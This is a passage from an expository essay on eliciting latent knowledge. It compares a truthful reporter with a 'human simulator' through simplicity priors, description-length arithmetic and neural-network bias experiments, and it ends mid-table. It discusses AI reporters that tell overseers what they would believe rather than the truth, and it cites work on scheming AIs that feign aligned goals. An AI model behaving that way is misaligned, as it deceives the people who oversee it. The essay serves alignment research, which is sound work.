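In every row S = T ⊕ D, so S is T with the answer flipped where D holds. Flipping the same answers again gives T = S ⊕ D. The equations match those for grue, with D in place of lateness. We can therefore define S from T and D, or T from S and D, with definitions of the same form.

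The symmetry holds only for yes-or-no questions. If the question is how many diamonds the vault holds, knowing that the person is wrong doesn't tell us which number they would give.

### How far apart the two complexities can be

Let K(T) be the length of the shortest program that gives T's answer to any case, given a full description of the room and the picture. K(S) and K(D) are the corresponding lengths for S and D. One way to write a program for S is to take the shortest programs for T and D and add a routine that runs both and flips the first answer whenever the second program outputs 1. If the routine takes *c* bits, then

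K(S) ≤ K(T) + K(D) + *c*

The same routine turns programs for S and D into a program for T, so

|K(T) − K(S)| ≤ K(D) + *c*

This is a case of a general rule in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that applying a computable function to an object raises its complexity by at most the function's own. Here the function is "flip the answers where D holds". If programs do not mark their own ends, we must also record the length of the first one. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, shows that this takes about twice the logarithm of the length, or 20 bits for a program of 1,000 bits.

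There is a reason D works in both directions. Bennett, Gács and colleagues (2010) point out in *Information Distance* that the exclusive-or of two unrelated random strings of equal length is a shortest program for turning either one into the other.

Suppose D is short because the person goes wrong exactly when someone has replaced the camera's footage. If D takes 30 bits and *c* is 10, the lengths of T and S differ by at most 40 bits. This still allows prior odds of up to 2^40 (about a trillion) to 1 in favour of either rule.

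If D is long, the bound allows a large gap between the lengths of S and T but does not require one, and either can be shorter. If a reviewer passes every piece of code, S is very short ("always yes"). D is then true of exactly the faulty code, so it is about as complex as T. When an absent-minded clerk sorts numbers into even and odd, T is very short, but a program for S has to include a record of the clerk's slips, and so does a program for D.

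We can also build a counterpart to the gruesome machine that runs each program as the ordinary machine would and then flips the answers where D holds. On this machine, T and S swap complexities. A ban on machines with long interpreters did not exclude the gruesome machine, because the flipping routine for emeralds was tiny. Here the routine has to contain a program for D, so if a person's mistakes take a million bits to describe, the ban excludes the flipping machine and the analogy with grue is weaker. But someone who took the flipping machine as the reference would exclude the ordinary one by the same test.

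### Truth plus errors, or appearances plus corrections

The case for T being simpler is that S seems to be T plus one person's particular errors. Two owners with different blind spots would follow different S rules, while T would be the same for both.

The argument that S is simpler starts from the fact that a person can answer only from what they can see. Computing S requires the contents of the picture and an account of how a viewer reacts to it. Computing T also requires accounting for every way the picture can misrepresent the diamond, including tricks that no viewer has thought of. On this view, T is S plus a long set of corrections.

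Neither argument proves its conclusion. "The truth plus errors" describes one program for S, so it gives only an upper limit on K(S). There may be a shorter program that doesn't use the truth, as in the extreme case of the reviewer who passes everything. "Appearances plus corrections" likewise gives only an upper limit on K(T).

The two arguments also start from different primitives. Suppose for illustration that D takes 300 bits in either of two languages, and ignore the small cost of the flipping routine:

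| | Primitives describe objects and their positions | Primitives describe pictures and viewers' verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| T | 20 bits | 320 bits |
| S | 320 bits | 20 bits |

The first argument takes objects as given, so specifying the viewer's verdict also requires a description of the viewer's eyes and brain. If we instead take the verdict as given, as the second argument does, we need an account of when viewers go wrong to specify the truth about the objects.

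### Why people go wrong where they do

The date in grue has no effect on emeralds. D is different, because optics and psychology can explain why the viewer makes a mistake in some scenes and not in others. For example, a perfect fake reflects light much as a diamond does, and old footage puts the same picture on the screen as a live view of the diamond on its pedestal.

On Norton's account, knowledge of this kind separates green from grue, since gems of one type share a colour but have no reason to share grueness. It does not separate T from S in the same way, because S is projectible too. Someone fooled by one perfect fake will probably be fooled by the next, so past answers support predictions about future ones. What we know about people supports extending S to new cases, just as what we know about diamonds supports extending T. The causes behind D also make it shorter than a list of unrelated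 mistakes would be, which tightens the bound on the difference in complexity between T and S.

Whether T or S is simpler depends on where the learner's primitives lie in the causal chain from the diamond to the person's answer, even though the order of that chain is an objective fact. The diamond reflects light, the light forms a picture, and the picture leads the person to an answer. A learner that represents the objects in the room can read off T at once but has to follow the whole chain to reach S. A learner that represents pictures is one step from S but has to work backwards to T, using other information such as what the vault's machinery did.

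T and S also differ from green and grue in how the data arose. Grue played no part in making emeralds green, but the supervisor's judgement produced every label, so S correctly describes where the labels came from. Christiano and colleagues make a similar point about a component that works out what a person would conclude. A learner that knows the labels are someone's opinions therefore has a reason other than simplicity to prefer S.

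But the developers are asking whether the diamond is there. In an ordinary scene, the diamond's presence also helped to produce the label, so T describes an earlier part of the same history. The learner can't choose between the rules without information about which question its output should answer, and the lengths of the rules don't provide it. So neither the causes of D nor the origin of the labels restores an objective ranking by simplicity, and the origin of the labels, if it matters at all, favors S.

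### The cost of wrong labels

So far, both rules have fitted every label. Once the training set contains a mistake, T fits only with a list of exceptions. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an essay for general readers, leaves out this possibility when it concludes that after a single mistake only the rule "tell what the human questioner thinks is the truth" will fit. We can work out how much complexity the list adds to T.

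The two-part description length of a data set is the length of a rule plus the length of whatever is needed to correct the rule on the data. A learner that uses this measure chooses the rule with the smallest total. Manoj and Srebro (2023), in *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*, show that if a rule is wrong on a fraction ε of *m* labels, correcting it takes about *m* × H(ε) bits, where

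H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

The remaining term grows only with the logarithm of *m* and of the input length. Their corrected program is the original rule ⊕ a program that outputs 1 for the exceptions, which is the same form as the equations for S and T.

With 10,000 labels and 2% errors, H(0.02) is about 0.1414, so encoding the exceptions to T takes about 1,414 bits, or about 7 bits per error. This is close to the number of bits needed to pick out one set of 200 labels from all possible sets of 200. Writing down each error's position separately would take about 2,660 bits.

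S needs no exceptions, but it may be the longer rule. Suppose that the errors follow a pattern that takes 300 bits to describe, and that S is therefore 300 bits longer than T. Leaving out the length of T, which both totals share, we get:

| Labels | Errors | T's exceptions | S's extra length | Shorter total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 141 bits | 300 bits | T, by 159 bits |
| 2,120 | 42 | 300 bits | 300 bits | Tie |
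| 5,000 | 100 | 707 bits | 300 bits | S, by 407 bits |
| 10,000 | 200 | 1,414 bits | 300 bits | S, by 1,114 bits |

S becomes simpler than T after about 2,120 labels. T's list of exceptions keeps getting longer, while the rule behind the errors stays the same length however many labels it explains.

If the errors are random, no 300-bit rule for them exists. Any program that reproduces the supervisor's labels has to contain roughly the same 1,414 bits as T's list of exceptions, so S is no shorter than T with its list. S has no advantage on new cases either, because past errors don't help to predict the next one.

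Even random errors can do some harm if the learner fits every label. Manoj and Srebro's proof keeps the list of exceptions short by using a random-looking function instead of storing the cases. The function is chosen because it happens to flip the answers that need flipping to match the training labels, and it also flips about 2% of answers to new cases. New labels from the same supervisor are also wrong 2% of the time, so the program disagrees with them in 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 3.92% of cases. A learner that accepts some training errors to keep its rule short can avoid this.

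Memorising noise also requires a larger neural network, if we measure size by the number of weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) considers the smallest network of a given depth that fits every label. When the labels contain noise, this network has to grow with the number of examples.

Networks trained in the usual way may not follow this arithmetic. In a further experiment with paired correct and false solutions, Krestnikov used false rules that stored 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. If description length determined the models' preference, they should have given the correct solution a larger share of the probability as the false rule got longer. In the models with 86 million parameters, that share was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% respectively, where 50% means no preference.

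The predictability of the false answer made more difference. In models with 474 million parameters, the correct share was 54.9% when the false answer was random and 43.4% when it depended on one visible digit. Krestnikov cautions that the lower figure could reflect less confidence in the correct answer rather than a shift towards the false rule. These experiments had equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so they do not test the 2% example directly, but they suggest that a rule's length in bits is a poor guide to how easily a network learns it.

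### Moving the crossing point

In general, S overtakes T when the number of labels reaches

*m* = [K(S) − K(T)] / H(ε)

Changing the language hardly affects H(ε), which depends only on how common the errors are. But it can change K(S) − K(T) a great deal, and each extra bit moves the crossing point by about 7 labels when 2% are wrong:

- If the primitives include what catches a viewer's eye, S might need only 60 bits more than T. It then wins after about 420 labels.
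- If the learner has to build the viewer out of physical terms, S might need 3,000 bits more. It then wins after about 21,200 labels.
- If S is the shorter rule to begin with, it leads before the first label.

The invariance theorem allows shifts of this size. If an interpreter in the other direction were as long as Tromp's Brainfuck interpreter, the theorem would allow a change of 1,658 bits, which would move the crossing point by about 11,700 labels.

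More careful labelling also delays the point at which a 300-bit pattern saves more bits than it takes to describe. If only one label in a thousand is wrong, that point comes after about 26,300 labels instead of 2,120. But those labels contain only 26 errors, compared with 42 before, because each exception takes more bits to identify when exceptions are rare.

Christiano and colleagues point out that a training method that favours T when the labels are perfect will still favour T when there are few enough errors. The number of errors it can tolerate depends on the size of T's advantage. By the calculation above, an advantage of 300 bits would be enough to tolerate about ten patterned errors in a billion labels. They suggest training an AI critic to point out how a person might be mistaken, so that the person can decline to judge doubtful cases. Developers could also look for the few labels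 that most affect what the model learns, and then recheck or discard them. These measures only protect an advantage that T already has.

How much harm a supervisor's errors do depends on the learner. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves a version of this for linear learners trained to minimise squared error. The harm comes from what remains of the supervisor's errors after the learning procedure, which a limited number of correct labels can reveal but unlabelled data cannot. Likewise, the 300 bits in the example depend on both the supervisor and the language.

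### Separating what people want from how they go wrong

The calculation takes T and D as given and measures how much complexity combining them adds. It is harder to work out, from a person's behaviour alone, which part of that behaviour reflects error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that simplicity is not enough to separate preferences from error, even with a complete record of what the person would do in every situation.

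They describe a person by a reward function, which scores actions by how much the person wants them, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's biases. For example, experiments have found that people offer different amounts for the same goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers. A sensible account gives such a person an ordinary liking for chocolate and a planner that irrelevant numbers can sway. But other pairs produce exactly the same behaviour:

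- The person wants nothing, and the planner simply carries out the behaviour.
- The person wants to do precisely what they do, and the planner always takes the most rewarding action.
- The person hates doing what they do, and the planner always takes the least rewarding action.
- The person wants the opposite of what the sensible account says, and the planner gets everything backwards.

We can construct the first three from any pair that fits by running its planner on its reward function and wrapping the resulting behaviour in a few lines of code. If those lines take at most *c* bits, each of the three is at most *c* bits more complex than the simplest pair that fits. The fourth is the sensible account with two minus signs added, so it is almost equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as rational,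 which observation alone cannot supply.

The same construction works for a supervisor. Suppose a learner is given all of S and looks for the simplest pair of a truth rule and an error pattern that combine to give S. The pair in which the truth is S and the supervisor is never wrong takes barely more bits to describe than S alone. The real pair, T and D, can be shorter than this by at most a constant, because adding the flipping routine to any program for T and D gives a program for S. Reversing every answer in both T and D gives another pair that fits and takes a few more bits to describe.

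Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the theorem depends on the language. The theorem is false in a language that abbreviates the sensible account to the single digit 0 and makes every other pair extremely long, so they restrict it to languages in which the wrapping and the minus signs add little length.

A critic can also accept the theorem and still hope that the simplest account is the sensible one. The theorem puts the strange pairs close to the minimum complexity, but the sensible account might be at the minimum itself, if wants and biases are the shortest way to generate what people do. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that it isn't. They argue that a sensible account has to specify the exact strength of every bias, that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even within one person, and that nobody has found a simple method for extracting preferences from behaviour.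 These considerations show that the sensible account is complicated, but behaviour is complicated too, and they don't show that the account adds much complexity to it.

Another objection is that the same argument would count against using simplicity to find physical laws, as physicists do. We could "explain" the history of the universe with empty initial conditions and a law that lists every event. The difference is that physicists mainly want predictions, and every pair on the list above predicts the same behaviour in every situation. *preferences as an instinctive stance*, a later post that defends the result, argues that we attribute preferences to people in order to satisfy those preferences, not to predict behaviour better. Two accounts with opposite reward functions predict the same behaviour, but a helper acting on one would do the opposite of a helper acting on the other.

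The vault is a more hopeful case than preferences. A diamond has effects that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as its weight on the pedestal, so a learner with enough sensors can find out that the owner is sometimes wrong. The learner still has to connect the word "diamond" in the question to the stone rather than to the owner's belief about it.

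## What an untrained neural network treats as simple

Nobody gives a neural network a list of primitives, yet it generalizes from a limited set of labels to new cases, so something in its design must serve as a language. We can look for this language before the labels have had any effect by studying networks with random weights.

A network computes its answer in layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies an activation function to the total. The standard activation function, ReLU, leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training starts from random weights.

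### The functions that random weights produce

A network with random weights computes some function. If we draw the weights repeatedly, the share of draws that produce a function *f* is its prior probability, P(*f*). Many settings of the weights compute the same function, and *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) summarises evidence that P(*f*) varies by orders of magnitude across functions.

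For a single unit with two yes-or-no inputs, we can work out the prior exactly. Let *a* and *b* each be 1 for yes and −1 for no, and let the unit answer yes if *w*₀ + *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* is positive. We draw the three numbers *w*₀, *w*₁ and *w*₂ independently from the same Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. The inputs have four combinations, and each can get either answer, so there are 16 possible functions:

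| Function | How many of this kind | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| Always yes; always no | 2 | 10.8% |
| *a*; not *a*; *b*; not *b* | 4 | 10.8% |
| One answer for a single combination and the other answer for the rest, such as "*a* and *b*" | 8 | 4.4% |
| *a* ⊕ *b*; its opposite | 2 | 0% |

If one of the three numbers is larger in absolute value than the other two combined, it alone determines every answer, which explains the first two rows. Exclusive-or never appears because no weights can produce it. The totals for (yes, yes) and (no, no) have the same sum as the totals for (yes, no) and (no, yes), so the first two totals cannot both be negative while the other two are both positive.

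This prior is far from uniform, even though we drew every weight in the same way and without reference to simplicity. We ask whether larger networks also have a non-uniform prior, and which functions it favours.

### Boolean functions of seven inputs

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) measures the prior for networks with seven yes-or-no inputs. These inputs have 2^7 = 128 combinations, so there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions. The networks were fully connected (each unit receives the output of every unit in the layer before), with ten layers of 40 units, which is enough to represent all the functions. Random weights were drawn 100 million times, and the resulting function was recorded each time.

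To measure complexity, they wrote each function as a string of 128 digits, giving its answers to the 128 combinations in a fixed order. They then applied a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which builds a dictionary of the new pieces it meets as it reads a string. A repetitive string needs only a small dictionary, so it counts as simple. If LZ(*f*) is the complexity of *f* on this measure, the prior follows the pattern

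P(*f*) ≲ 2^(−*r* × LZ(*f*) + *s*)

where *r* and *s* are constants that don't depend on *f*. The limit on a function's probability therefore falls exponentially as its complexity rises.

A function's probability must fall exponentially with its complexity to offset the growing number of complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so if each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. If the probability falls a little more slowly, as 2^(−0.8K), the functions with complexity 100 together get 2^(0.2 × 50) = 1,024 times as much probability as those with complexity 50, and a random draw will nearly always be complex.

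Mingard and colleagues used this sensitivity to test whether the prior affects what a trained network learns. They used tanh, an activation function that squeezes every total into the range from −1 to 1, because ReLU's prior barely changes when the random weights are larger. They varied the standard deviation of the weights from 1 to 8. At a standard deviation of 1, the prior resembled that of a ReLU network, and the total probability was nearly level across complexities. At 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but this did not make up for the much larger number of complex ones.

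They then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 combinations until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit each training set, and a learner that picks among them at random does no better than chance on the test. On simple targets, the networks with larger weights made many more errors than those with smaller weights. The researchers examined three cases closely, with 1,000 random starts each. In these, the networks with larger weights typically found functions more complex than the target, while those with smaller weights most often found a simpler one. Both did badly on very complex targets. Averaged over all possible targets, neither would beat the random learner, so the prior that favors simpler functions helps only if the targets people care about also tend to be simple.

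Bayes' theorem applies here as it did to T and S, whose odds it left unchanged. Among the functions that fit the labels, a function's probability after training should be proportional to its prior probability P(*f*). Mingard and colleagues used this rule and some approximations to predict how complex the functions found by stochastic gradient descent would be, and the predictions captured the main trends across targets and training set sizes. Larger initial weights and more layers also made tanh networks worse at recognising images of handwritten digits and everyday objects.

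The prior does not fully determine what a trained network learns. *"Deep lifts"* (2026) mentions a result that gradient methods can outperform random sampling of weights on matrix factorisation, which means writing a table of numbers as a product of smaller tables. Mingard and colleagues say their account explains why large networks generalise at all, and they accept that gradient descent adds useful biases, particularly through the features it learns.

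### How the bias changes with the design

The tanh experiment shows that the bias towards simplicity varies between networks. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) investigated what it depends on. They gave random weights to networks of many designs, plotted each network's output over a grid of inputs, and measured its complexity in three ways: by how rapidly the output varied, by the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and by Lempel-Ziv compression.

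| Simpler functions | More complex functions | No effect |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and similar activation functions | Other activation functions, such as tanh and sine | Number of units in a layer |
| Small weights | Large weights | Size of the added constants |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard average and spread | More layers | |
| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | Multiplying internal values together | |

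Plain ReLU networks are an exception to two of these entries, because neither larger weights nor more layers made their functions noticeably more complex. Part of the reason is that, ignoring the constants, doubling every weight in a ReLU network multiplies the output by a positive number, which cannot change a yes into a no. Tanh, by contrast, is nearly a straight line for small totals but almost a sudden step for large ones, so larger weights turn gentle slopes into sharp edges.

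Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for slowly varying functions. Its weights set the strengths of a fixed collection of waves, with every frequency equally represented. With random weights, its output looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train the network, but it was practically useless. So a network can be trainable and expressive without the usual bias.

In one of their experiments, each picture showed a handwritten digit beside a band of colour. The label was proportional to both the digit and the strength of the colour, so a network could predict it from either. The researchers multiplied the total inside each unit by a constant, which has the same effect as larger weights. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activation functions, networks trained on the same labels learned the colour more easily when the constant was small and the digit more easily when it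 was intermediate.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, went further by using an algorithm to design the activation function. They trained networks on collages of a handwritten digit and a photograph of an object, either of which was enough to predict the label. A ReLU network relied entirely on the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. With one of the designed activation functions, the network relied more on the photograph, and with another it relied more on the digit. With long enough training, however, the networks went back to relying mainly on the simpler feature.

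However, the algorithm designed these activation functions using extra examples in which only one half of the collage predicted the label. A developer who wanted to favour T over S in this way would need correct labels for scenes in which D holds, and could instead add those labelled scenes to the training set. The experiment shows that a network's design can determine which of two rules it learns, but the developer still needs information about which design to choose.

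The same team's results on other data suggest that ReLU is so common because it fits the problems on which researchers developed it. For classifying images, the algorithm rediscovered a function very close to a smooth version of ReLU that engineers already use. For sums in modular arithmetic, it found wavy functions that could let networks learn about ten times as fast as with ReLU. ReLU is a little like "green" in Goodman's account of entrenchment, except that engineers have discarded designs that failed.

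Transformers, the networks behind current language models, inherit these biases from their components. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues sampled 1,000 sequences from untrained copies of GPT-2, an early language model, each with its own random weights. The sequences were fairly repetitive, and their complexity varied with the activation function much as in the smaller networks. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) optimised the activation functions of small transformers for particular tasks. The transformers learned some arithmetic tasks in a half to a third of the usual training time, but an activation function optimised for one task often did worse than the standard one on another. For English text and computer code, the gains were small and transferred well. All these models were tiny by current standards, and the differences may shrink with more data.

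So the neural network designs that people use have a strong bias towards simplicity, but not every possible design does.

### Recoding the inputs

The form in which a network receives its inputs can matter as much as its design. The single unit from earlier can learn *a* by giving it one non-zero weight, and it cannot learn *a* ⊕ *b* at all. Suppose we now supply *a* ⊕ *b* and *b* as the two inputs, in place of *a* and *b*. No information is lost, because (*a* ⊕ *b*) ⊕ *b* = *a*. But the unit can now learn *a* ⊕ *b* with one weight, and *a* has become the exclusive-or of its two inputs:

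| Function | Prior with inputs *a* and *b* | Prior with inputs *a* ⊕ *b* and *b* |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 10.8% | 0% |
| *a* ⊕ *b* | 0% | 10.8% |
| *b* | 10.8% | 10.8% |

To apply this to the vault, let *a* be T and *b* be D, so that *a* ⊕ *b* is S. One unit receives T and D as inputs, and another receives S and D. We train both on scenes in which D never holds, with equal numbers of yes and no labels and all weights starting at zero. D is the same in every scene, so it doesn't help distinguish yes from no, and its weight stays at zero. The first unit puts all its weight on T and the second on S, so they give different answers about the perfect fake even though they were trained on the same scenes and labels.

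No developer could supply T as an input, since then there would be nothing to learn. The example is also extreme because a single unit can represent so little. With a hidden layer, a network can compute exclusive-or. If we code yes as 1 and no as 0, then

*a* ⊕ *b* = ReLU(*a* − *b*) + ReLU(*b* − *a*)

which takes six weights. In larger networks, recoding therefore changes which functions are probable and not which are possible.

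Some recodings change nothing. Suppose we rotate the inputs by 45 degrees and supply *u* = (*a* + *b*)/√2 and *v* = (*a* − *b*)/√2. The unit's total is then

*w*₀ + *w*₁*u* + *w*₂*v* = *w*₀ + [(*w*₁ + *w*₂)/√2] *a* + [(*w*₁ − *w*₂)/√2] *b*

The two numbers in square brackets are independent Gaussian weights with the same spread as *w*₁ and *w*₂. The prior is therefore the same as before the rotation, even though each new input mixes the two old ones. This also holds for a fully connected network of any depth whose first-layer weights are independent Gaussians with equal spread, because the inputs reach the later layers only through the first.

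The two recodings differ in their effect on geometry. Suppose the four combinations of *a* and *b* are the corners of a square. A rotation turns the whole square and preserves the distances between corners. The exclusive-or recoding swaps two neighbouring corners and leaves the other two in place, so (yes, yes) and (no, no), which were opposite corners, become neighbours. For Gaussian weights, the prior depends on the inputs only through their lengths and the angles between them. So some changes of vocabulary that would matter to someone counting words don't affect this kind of network, but any change in which cases lie close together does. Gärdenfors's test for natural properties, based on whether a property fills a convex region, depended on the choice of axes in a similar way.

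Engineers have long used recoding to make hard functions easy. Suppose a network has to tell whether a whole number *n* between 0 and 15 is even. If its only input is *n*, its answer has to switch 15 times as *n* increases. If we add the input cos(π*n*), which is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, a single weight is enough. Inputs of this kind are called Fourier features, and the well-known 2020 paper *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains* describes their use. In the 2025 study, Teney and colleagues let an algorithm learn a separate encoding for each column of a data table, a method that includes Fourier features as a special case. On 16 datasets, networks with these encodings gave the best results of any network in the study, and sometimes beat decision trees, which usually outperform networks on such data.

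A poor encoding can also make a rule harder to learn without changing the rule. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) took six arithmetic tasks and added between 10 and 40 random bits to each input, which the correct rule ignored. The networks still learned to fit their training data, but the delay before they answered new cases correctly grew roughly exponentially with the number of added bits. A program written in an ordinary programming language would need almost no extra code to ignore those bits.

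### Code length and parameters used

Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes two meanings of "simple" in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might pretend to share their developers' goals. In the first, re-writing simplicity, a network's algorithm is simpler if it would make a shorter program when rewritten in a language such as Python. In the second, parameter simplicity, the algorithm is simpler, roughly, if the network uses fewer parameters, such as weights, to encode it.

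Re-writing simplicity depends on which programming language we choose, and Carlsmith doubts that the invariance constant is always small enough to ignore. Parameter simplicity doesn't require a separate language. Training also has a reason to use fewer parameters for a given algorithm, because the rest can be used to improve performance in other ways. Carlsmith therefore mostly uses parameter simplicity, though he leaves open exactly how to measure it.

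A function with a short program can use many parameters when written as a neural network. One short line of Python can check whether the number of yeses is odd for any number of inputs. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can do this for 20 inputs with 20 hidden units, which takes 400 weights from the inputs. The same construction takes four million such weights for 2,000 inputs, because their number grows with the square of the number of inputs.

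Even parameter simplicity differs from the network's prior. When we rotated the inputs by 45 degrees, the number of weights needed for *a* rose from one to two, because *a* = (*u* + *v*)/√2, but its probability stayed at 10.8%. Training can also fail to find a function that needs few parameters. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes a proof by Shoshani and Shamir that ReLU networks with one hidden layer fail to learn such odd-or-even rules, and that the difficulty grows exponentially with the number of inputs. These rules are hard to learn because knowing all but one of the inputs gives no information about the answer, so learning part of the rule doesn't improve the network's predictions.

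For T and S, this means that a short English or Python description of "say whether the diamond is there" is weak evidence about what a network will learn. "Diamond" is a single word in the description, but a network that receives pixels has to use parameters to recognise a diamond, and it may need others to recognise what a viewer would notice. How many it needs for each depends on the features it already has, which for a large model come mostly from earlier training.

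Carlsmith also warns against a third usage, "trivial simplicity", in which people call a hypothesis simple just because it has a high prior probability. Networks would then favour simple functions by definition. Mingard and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring complexity with a compression method that doesn't depend on the network. They could therefore have found that networks don't favour simple functions, and this was partly true of the networks with large weights.

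### Whether a compressor can stand in for simplicity

Mingard and colleagues describe Lempel-Ziv complexity as a proxy for Kolmogorov complexity and suggest exploring the connection with Solomonoff's theory of prediction. Sterkenburg objects to this step in their paper. The discovery that some networks have a prior resembling that of a popular compressor is interesting and possibly important, Sterkenburg thinks, but it is not useful, and perhaps not even meaningful, to call that prior an approximation to the universal prior.

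The reason is Sterkenburg's objection to all such claims, that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's prior on some universal machine. That leaves a particular inductive bias that matches one kind of compressor.

The best defence of the proxy is that the choice of compressor seems to make little difference. Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other complexity measures. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues found close correlations between their three measures, although one is based on repeated pieces of a string and the others on waves and polynomials. This agreement would be surprising if each measure reflected only its inventor's taste. There is also a theoretical reason to expect it, since the exponential limit on P(*f*) resembles a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity, and a similar limit holds for many other systems that turn random inputs into structured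 outputs. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, even say that there is "an objective sense" in which 1001011100 is more random than 0101010101.

This defence rebuts the suggestion that the result is an accident of one compression method, but the measures agree mainly on which functions are structured and which look like noise. Carlsmith grants that different measures of simplicity often give similar results but notes that this could have many explanations. One is that the measures share an encoding. Lempel-Ziv complexity, for instance, depends on the order in which we list the 128 combinations of inputs. In ordinary counting order, the function that copies the first input is written as 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, which compresses very well. If we shuffle the list, the same function looks like 128 coin tosses. The network's prior for it stays the same, because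 the order of the list doesn't affect the network. The compressor therefore matches the network only when that order reflects how the inputs are encoded.

The limit on P(*f*) is also only an upper bound. It keeps complex functions from being very probable but doesn't guarantee that simple ones are probable. Finzi and colleagues give an extreme example of a simple object that looks complex. A good pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a small random key into a long string. The string has low Kolmogorov complexity, but no reasonably fast test can distinguish it from coin tosses, so it looks like noise to any observer with limited computing power. Finzi and colleagues conclude that how much structure there is to learn in data depends on the observer.

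T and S are both highly structured, since T depends on the position of an object and S on the habits of a viewer. By all the measures, a network is biased toward either of them over a rule that answers at random on new scenes. None of the experiments on random weights compares two structured rules, and the recoded unit shows that the result of such a comparison can reverse when the inputs change. When the network is a reporter added to a predictor, its inputs are the predictor's internal state, so the predictor's training determines how they are encoded.

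## Simplicity penalties and the human simulator

Christiano and colleagues call the vault's question-answering component the reporter. They modelled it precisely enough to compare what it would need to follow T with what it would need to follow S, and used the model to test whether a penalty on the reporter's structure would select for truthful answers.

### Two models of the same room

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, which is a set of variables, or nodes, joined by arrows. An arrow from "a thief gets in" to "the diamond is on its pedestal" means that the chance of the diamond being there depends on whether a thief got in. Inference means fixing the values of the observed nodes and working out the probabilities of the others.

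The predictor fixes the opening footage and the proposed actions, infers the probabilities of its other nodes, and reads off what the camera will show next. The person labeling a training scene sees the opening footage, the actions and the later footage. They infer the probabilities of the other nodes in their own net, then answer from the nodes the question concerns.

The two nets can have quite different nodes. The person might have a single node for the diamond's whereabouts, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might have a node for every position in space, recording what is there. A reporter has to get from the predictor's nodes to an answer in the person's terms, and it can do so in two ways:

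| Step | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the predictor's nodes for the contents of the room | Reads only the opening footage, the actions and the predicted footage |
| 2 | Converts them into values of the person's nodes, for example by checking each position for the diamond | Runs the person's own inference on this footage |
| 3 | Answers from the person's nodes | Answers from the person's nodes |

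Suppose the person thinks there is a 50% chance that a thief has taken the diamond, and a 0.1% chance that such a thief also hacked the camera to show it in place. Seeing the diamond in the predicted footage raises the person's probability that it is there to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.001), or 99.9%, so the human simulator answers yes. If the predictor's nodes represent the diamond as being in a van two streets away, the direct translator answers no. The direct translator is only as accurate as the predictor, but it reports what the predictor has computed.

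Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that no real network is a tidy Bayes net. Their method is a game in which one side proposes a training strategy and the other describes a possible case where it fails. They see no reason to think a strategy that fails with a tidy predictor would be safe with a messy one.

### Penalising complexity

Both reporters fit every correct label. To separate them, developers can add a penalty based on how the reporter is built rather than on its answers, such as the sum of its squared weights. Training should then end with the reporter that has the smaller penalty.

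The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues does not rule this out, because a method with such a penalty favors one of the two reporters over the other. They also prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a learner can predict, every system that performs optimally simulates the evaluator. A penalty could then produce an honest reporter only if it outweighed that reporter's worse training performance.

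If the labels are correct, there is a good argument for penalising complexity. The human simulator must contain everything the person believes about how the world works, and a way to do inference. The direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. If developers trained a reporter to answer a single question, the translator would need very few definitions, while the simulator would still need the whole human model.

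The counterexample is a very large predictor. The simulator's complexity depends only on the person's net, but the translator has to define its concepts using the predictor's nodes. To count the people in a room, a translator might have to define a person in terms of rigid bodies, molecules, atoms or fields, and each further layer makes the definition longer.

Christiano and colleagues work out an example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and every other cell is dead at the next step. The predictor models every cell, but the people in this world see only the total number of live cells in large blocks. They explain these totals with five kinds of object, such as one that drifts diagonally and one that flickers. The translator needs the exact pattern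 of cells for each kind of object, while the simulator needs the rules by which people expect the objects to behave. The patterns grow in proportion to the number of cells, which is faster than the rules grow.

Invented figures can illustrate this. If each of the five kinds of object occupies *n* cells, at one bit per cell, the translator needs 5*n* bits. Suppose the simulator needs 2,000 bits for the objects' habits and for inference, plus a size and a speed for each kind of object. Each of these ten numbers takes about log₂ *n* bits, so the simulator needs a total of about 2,000 + 10 log₂ *n* bits.

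| Cells per object | Direct translator | Human simulator | Shorter reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
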